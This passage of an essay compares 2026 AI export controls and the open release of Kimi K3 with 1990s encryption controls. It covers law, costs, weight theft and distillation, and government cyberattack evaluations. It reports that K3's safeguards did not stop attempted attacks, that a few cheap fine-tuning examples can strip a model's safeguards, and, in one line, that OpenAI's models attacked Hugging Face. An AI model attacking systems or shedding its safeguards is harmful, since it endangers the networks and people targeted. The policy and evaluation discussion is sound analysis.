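People use Fable 5 by sending requests over the internet, while the weights stay on the developer's machines. BIS had long held that this kind of remote use of software is not an export, as long as the user does not receive the software's source code or other controlled technology. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies widely relied on and that BIS still had on its website in June 2026.

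The letter to Anthropic assumed that BIS already had power over remote access to controlled items. At the time, Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS that power. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked it. This reading is reasonable but not conclusive, because Congress sometimes passes laws to remove doubt about a power that an agency already claims.

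It was also unclear what the department was controlling. The AI Diffusion Rule had covered model weights, but the letter covered the models themselves. The regulations define controlled "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use another item, such as a machine or a program. According to Mayer Brown, the letter did not identify any item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was required. Officials may have been trying to control only the models' most dangerous answers, such as working attack code, which would be a narrower claim than power over AI models in general.

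The department cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation that lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The letter applied that regulation to every foreigner, including a Canadian who had never dealt with either country, and Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented.

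Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's legal authority. The case was still pending when Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement. A judge may now decide that the dispute is over, as Patel eventually did with Bernstein's challenge to the relaxed encryption rules. If so, the department could send a similar letter to another developer without a court having ruled on whether it has the authority to do so.

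The November rule relies less on this disputed reading. It requires a licence to ship the chips to a data centre or hand them over to a new user, and does not treat a Chinese customer's remote session as an export. This approach works best for chips that have not yet left the exporter. For chips already installed abroad, BIS has to treat a change of customers as a new transfer, and Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about existing data centres "contestable".

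## Where model weights resemble encryption software and where they differ

The AI Diffusion Rule controlled a model as a file, while the letter to Anthropic controlled it as a service. Officials in the 1990s never had to choose between the two, because a foreign customer could use an encryption program only by receiving a copy. On 27 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, then among the strongest open-weight models. Its details allow a numerical comparison.

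| Feature | Encryption software in the 1990s | A leading AI model in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | One floppy disk | 1.56 terabytes for K3 |
| Making | One programmer or a few volunteers | A company with thousands of specialised chips |
| Running | A home computer | At least eight large server chips for K3 |
| Selling without handing over a copy | Impractical | Normal for closed models |
| Foreign products | As strong as American ones | Some months behind on hacking skills |
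| People who must use it for it to work | Two | One |

### Copying

K3's weights contain 2.8 trillion numbers, called parameters. Its files on Hugging Face, where developers share models, total 1.56 terabytes. A line carrying 1 gigabit a second can move them in roughly three and a half hours. A good 1994 modem, at 28,800 bits a second, would have needed almost 14 years.

For a company or a university, copying K3 is about as easy as copying PGP was. The whole model fits on a drive that an engineer could forget in a coat pocket, like the floppy disks in Altman and McGlone's example. Once the files were published, Moonshot could not recall them, just as Zimmermann could not recall PGP.

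But nobody could export a large model as a book. A printed page of 5,000 characters holds 2,500 bytes if each byte takes two characters, so K3 would fill more than 600 million pages. At the pace of the two men who scanned and corrected PGP 5.5, the job would take about 1,400 years without a break. An exemption for printed material, like the one the Commerce Department gave source code, would not help someone who wanted to publish weights.

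### Making

Zimmermann wrote PGP 1.0 on his own from published mathematics. A frontier model costs far more to make. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that chips and staff each cost tens of millions of dollars for models such as GPT-4, and that the largest training runs would cost over $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. Woodward and Rogoyski, who cite that paper, write that costs at the leading edge grow by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year, which would multiply them by 8 to 43 over three years.

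Few countries have the machines that AI needs. *The Open Weight Paradox* cites an estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in AI clusters and China about 15 percent. It also reports a count of 39 countries with public cloud data centres, only 30 of which offered the graphics chips that AI uses. If encryption had had so few possible suppliers, officials in the 1990s could have dealt with each one. But some of the possible suppliers of AI models are Chinese, and the United States can't license what they publish.

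How Moonshot trained K3 under American chip controls is in dispute. According to *Kimi K3正式开源* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, the company said new techniques had helped it make up for limited computing power, and it put the efficiency gain over an earlier Kimi model at about 2.5 times. White House officials accused Moonshot of training K3 on restricted Nvidia chips. Moonshot had not publicly answered, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*.

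If the accusation is correct, K3 is evidence that companies can evade the chip controls. If it is wrong, a company can get near the frontier without the restricted chips. Either way, there is less reason to expect the controls to keep Chinese developers far behind, although K3 might have been stronger or released earlier without them.

Moonshot also published a technical report on its methods and three of the engineering tools behind K3. Like the cryptography papers of the 1970s, these can teach other people how to build their own systems. But they would still need the chips to train a model, whereas a reader of the RSA paper could write an encryption program at home.

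### Running

PGP ran on ordinary PCs and on the Amiga, but K3 needs far more memory. K3 is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many parts, only a few of which process any given piece of text. It activates 104 billion parameters at a time, under 4 percent of the total, but the rest must also stay in fast memory because the next word may need a different set.

According to the cloud company Runpod, the smallest single machine that officially supports K3 has eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. Eight of the earlier B200 chips have 1,536 gigabytes of memory in total, slightly too little to load it. One user on Hugging Face reported running K3 on sixteen older H200 chips. It took 13 minutes to start and produced about 17 tokens (words or fragments of words) a second for one request, or 147 a second across 54 simultaneous requests. If an H200 costs about $30,000, the sixteen chips alone would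 cost nearly half a million dollars. Moonshot recommends 64 chips or more, according to Hyperstack, another cloud company.

An individual is unlikely to spend that much, but a bank, a government office or a well-funded criminal group might. Any of them could instead rent the machine or pay a hosting company that runs an open model for many customers. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute, compared the price of running one long simulated cyberattack with different models. At the developers' advertised prices, a run cost about $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models.

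The November 2026 rule on rented computing power can hinder training a large model or serving one to millions of people, but it would not affect a small group running K3 on sixteen H200s. Those chips have a total processing performance of about 250,000, roughly 2 percent of the level at which a data centre serving Chinese customers needs a licence.

Smaller open models run on ordinary computers with free programs such as Ollama. They are much weaker than K3, but hardware requirements only temporarily limit who can run a model of a given ability. *The Open Weight Paradox* cites Stanford's finding that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

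PGP spread slowly partly because both people in a conversation needed it. A hacker can use a capable model without anyone else downloading it, so slow adoption of model weights would be less reassuring.

### Theft and distillation

Netscape had to deliver its encryption to the customer's computer, where Fortify could later unlock it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells only the model's answers. The developer can watch for misuse, close an account, tighten its safeguards, or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did in one evening. No maker of encryption software had this control, and officials who want to restrict a model can use that control too.

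Once a developer publishes its weights, it permanently loses that control. AISI points out that anyone who has the file can run it where nobody is monitoring, and can often undo the training that taught the model to refuse harmful requests. *The Open Weight Paradox* cites an experiment in which ten chosen training examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to compromise a model's safeguards. The researchers did this to both open and closed models, using a customer fine-tuning service for the closed ones, but the developer of a closed model can stop offering that service.

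A thief can get around a developer's secrecy by copying the weight file, and then has the whole model and no longer needs the developer. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND study (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), listed 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's weights and concluded that protecting them from the most capable states would take much more investment over several years.

The size of the file makes it a little easier to protect. If a company limits the data leaving its secure systems to 10 megabits a second, a file as large as K3 takes two weeks to copy out, and somebody may notice. Anthropic announced controls of this kind in 2025. They would not stop an insider with access to the disks.

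A government that stole a model would also have good reason to keep it to itself. PGP became widely available once it was posted to Usenet, but stolen weights might reach only one intelligence agency. Even though the theft would matter a great deal to the country that lost them, the public would see no sign that a control had failed.

The other way around controls on weights is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A developer might send a stronger model a million programming problems, keep the answers that pass a test, and train its own model to produce similar ones, all without access to the stronger model's weights. Doing the same with a cipher's output would have been pointless in the 1990s, since well-encrypted text looks random and the encryption methods were already public. A company that sells a model's answers can limit how many each customer gets and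 look for suspicious accounts, but heavy use doesn't prove distillation, because ordinary business customers also send huge numbers of requests.

The White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Semafor's opinion column *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* mentions a TechCrunch report that some AI experts doubted this. The dates also give some reason for doubt. The public had less than three weeks of access to Fable 5, from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July, before Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. That may be enough time to collect useful answers for the last stage of training, but it can't explain most of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot could have used older models too, but that would be a different accusation.

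The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might explain why K3 is so much weaker at cyberattacks than at other tasks. This is plausible because Fable 5 blocked requests for help with cyberattacks, so its answers would have contained few attacks for K3 to learn from. But the gap might also exist because K3's developer focused on office work and programming, which customers pay for.

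### What Kimi K3 can do

In the 1990s the two sides argued about how good foreign encryption was but published almost no test results. Two governments tested K3, a foreign model, and published its scores before anyone could download the weights.

According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, K3 performed worse overall than the best closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but better than the other models the company tested. The published scores are close on many tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, K3 scored 88.3, Fable 5 88.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol 88.8. The gap was wider on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where K3 scored 43.5 without tools and Fable 5 scored 53.3.

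Moonshot ran many of these tests itself. Semafor's columnist compared AI benchmarks to take-home exams, where cheating is fairly easy, and thought K3 was disappointing in practice.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured only K3's skill at cyberattacks. Their assessment, published on 23 July, used two tests (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). One is ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, which gives a model 41 known weaknesses in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. The model must turn each weakness into a working attack and earns partial credit for progress. The hardest step is to make the target computer run any code the attacker chooses. K3 scored 32 percent, and GLM-5.2, previously the most cyber-capable open-weight model, scored 24 percent.

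The second test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network of about 20 computers. An attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps in order, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench tasks ending with full control, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
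| Complete network attacks in 10 attempts | Not reported | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

K3's single complete attack is probably the most important result, because the only publicly released models that had finished the network before were four closed ones. UK AISI / CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests.

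These results probably make the gap look wider than it was for an ordinary attacker. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions block much of this work, while K3's users can use its full ability. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would be harder to attack than the test suggests. The estimate of K3's overall cyber ability is also uncertain because it depends on ExploitBench alone.

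Shortly before K3's weights came out, AISI estimated how far open models lagged behind closed ones by matching GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro to earlier closed models that performed about as well. On a set of 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro was about five months behind on the short tasks and did worse on the network.

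AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for the open models released between January and September 2025. It trusted the short tasks more than the network test. It also said it had made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true lag may be a little shorter.

It is uncertain whether the lag will keep shrinking. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps that AISI had seen, and its estimate does not show how soon open models will repeat them. The security company Irregular found some evidence that open models were following. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025 no publicly evaluated model could solve anything in one set of long attack scenarios. Closed models began solving some in early 2026, and K3, an open model, did so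 in July. Irregular still found that the best closed models were clearly better at completing long attacks.

Encryption has no good equivalent to this kind of lag. A 128-bit program from Sydney protected a message as well as one from California, and the customer had no use for anything stronger. An AI model can always be better, so a foreign model may be good enough for most buyers while the leading companies still have abilities that nobody else has. A foreign-availability test for models would have to specify which ability to compare and how many months behind counts as equal.

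AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, by using the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Four to seven months is short for a hospital that takes a year to replace its software. Open models can also help defenders. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face used them to fend off the attack by OpenAI's models that July.

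### Whether publishing weights is protected speech

An American developer told to get a licence before publishing weights would probably cite Bernstein, who persuaded two courts that source code was speech. That argument is weaker for weights. Cryptographers testified that they wrote source code for each other to read, but nobody writes weights, and a person who opens the file sees trillions of numbers. Judge Fletcher gave no opinion on object code, which is closer to speech than weights are because it comes from something a programmer wrote.

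Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) that people generally distribute weights for machines to use, not to communicate with readers. He concluded that the court cases on source code therefore do not settle whether the First Amendment protects weights. He rejected only a general right. A researcher who published a small model to demonstrate a scientific finding would have a stronger claim to protection than a company releasing a product.

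The argument for protecting weights can instead start from what a model produces. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Volokh, Lemley and Henderson were inclined to think that the First Amendment protects an AI program's answers, mainly because users have a right to receive information and to use the program to express themselves. If so, a ban on publishing weights might restrict users' rights even if the weights themselves express nothing. Law professor Peter Salib rejected the premise that outputs are protected in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024).

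AISI notes that some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to model weights. This resembles Abelson's evidence that other people examine source code for flaws. The resemblance is only partial, because researchers can publish their findings about a model without publishing the model.

A court that gave weights some protection as speech would probably still apply the test from *O'Brien*, and the government would have better evidence of harm than it had against Snuffle, because it could show what the model does. It would have more trouble proving that a licence rule reduced the harm when anyone could download a similar model from China. Patel and Fletcher found that the encryption rules gave officials no deadline and no judge to answer to. Rules on weights could have the same weakness, whether or not weights are fully protected as speech.

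The encryption lawsuits did not address import restrictions, because the United States did not restrict imports of encryption. K3 raises that issue because Moonshot published its weights abroad, so a government that wanted to keep them from Americans would have to restrict what Americans may receive. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. A downloaded model is very different from a pamphlet, but a ban on K3 inside the United States would also have to be reconciled with that decision.

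### What people conclude from the encryption precedent

Many opponents of restrictions expect model weights to spread despite controls, as PGP did. The Semafor columnist wrote that banning powerful open models might sound ideal but that enforcing a ban is "futile", and that governments should prepare for anyone being able to download such models and use them without guardrails. *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that one country's restrictions are unlikely to contain files that are so easy to copy, and may push users towards smuggled chips and unsupervised foreign providers.

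On 24 July 2026 a group of companies made a similar case in a public letter urging Washington not to impose sweeping restrictions on downloadable models. Digital Trends reported that the signatories grew from 25 to 50 within a day and came to include Google and OpenAI. Amazon and Anthropic had not signed. Some signatories had an interest in the outcome. Nvidia, for example, whose chief executive backed the campaign, sells chips to people who run open models.

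This position relies on two conditions that defeated the 1990s controls and also hold for K3: easy copying and capable suppliers abroad. These conditions don't show that a developer will inevitably lose control of weights it has never released, because PGP's spread began with a person who chose to give it away. Lawful demand, which moved Congress in 1999, may matter as much. A foreign bank that wants to run a model on its own machines can now get one from China, and American companies that can't offer one will complain, as software companies did about Brokat.

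A different view is that governments can't recall released weights but can still control closed weights and chips. AISI supports the first half of this view when it calls open release of highly capable cyber models a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", though it also lists benefits of openness and does not call for a ban. The case for controlling chips depends on conditions that were missing in the 1990s, when encryption didn't require a large company or rare machines. AT&T's telephone is a closer precedent for this view than PGP, because one company made it and wanted the government's business.

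Chips are physical, but they can still be smuggled in quantities large enough to matter. *The Open Weight Paradox* reports that the Justice Department broke up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips. Running together nonstop at 10^15 operations per second each, they could reach the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10^26 operations in just over seven months. Real training would take longer because it never reaches full speed, and the chips probably did not all go to one buyer.

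*The Open Weight Paradox* proposes keeping weights open and putting the safeguards in the chips. A chip could, for example, keep a verifiable record of large training runs or require authorisation for some workloads. Clipper also put the government's safeguard into hardware. It failed partly because customers could encrypt in software instead, whereas AI chips have no software substitute. But chips sold before the change would lack the feature, and foreign buyers might distrust an American mechanism, as manufacturers expected them to distrust Clipper. The proposal also faces the objection that Abelson and colleagues made to key recovery, that attackers could take over a built-in means of control.

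Others think the danger justifies broader, internationally agreed limits on research as well as on models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the size of training runs, track chips to verify the cap, and prohibit research that could lead to systems far more capable than people. They think such systems could cause human extinction, a far larger harm than the NSA ever attributed to encryption.

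The proposal is meant to supply two things the encryption controls lacked: an agreement that included the other main producers and some control over the knowledge itself. Wassenaar exempted free software, and the NSA never gained control over research. Supporters can argue that verification would be easier this time, because large training runs need buildings full of chips and a lot of electricity, whereas nobody could have inspected every programmer's home. But a ban on research would be much harder to verify than a cap on training, and in the United States it would face a stronger First Amendment challenge than a rule about weights.

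*The Open Weight Paradox* also proposes an international body, modelled loosely on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The body would make open models safer so that countries without large data centres could go on using them, but those countries would have to trust the governments that ran it. Woodward and Rogoyski expect most states to remain dependent on the United States and China for frontier models, so they want open-weight models kept in reserve. European governments reacted to Echelon in much the same way, deciding that they needed their own encryption.
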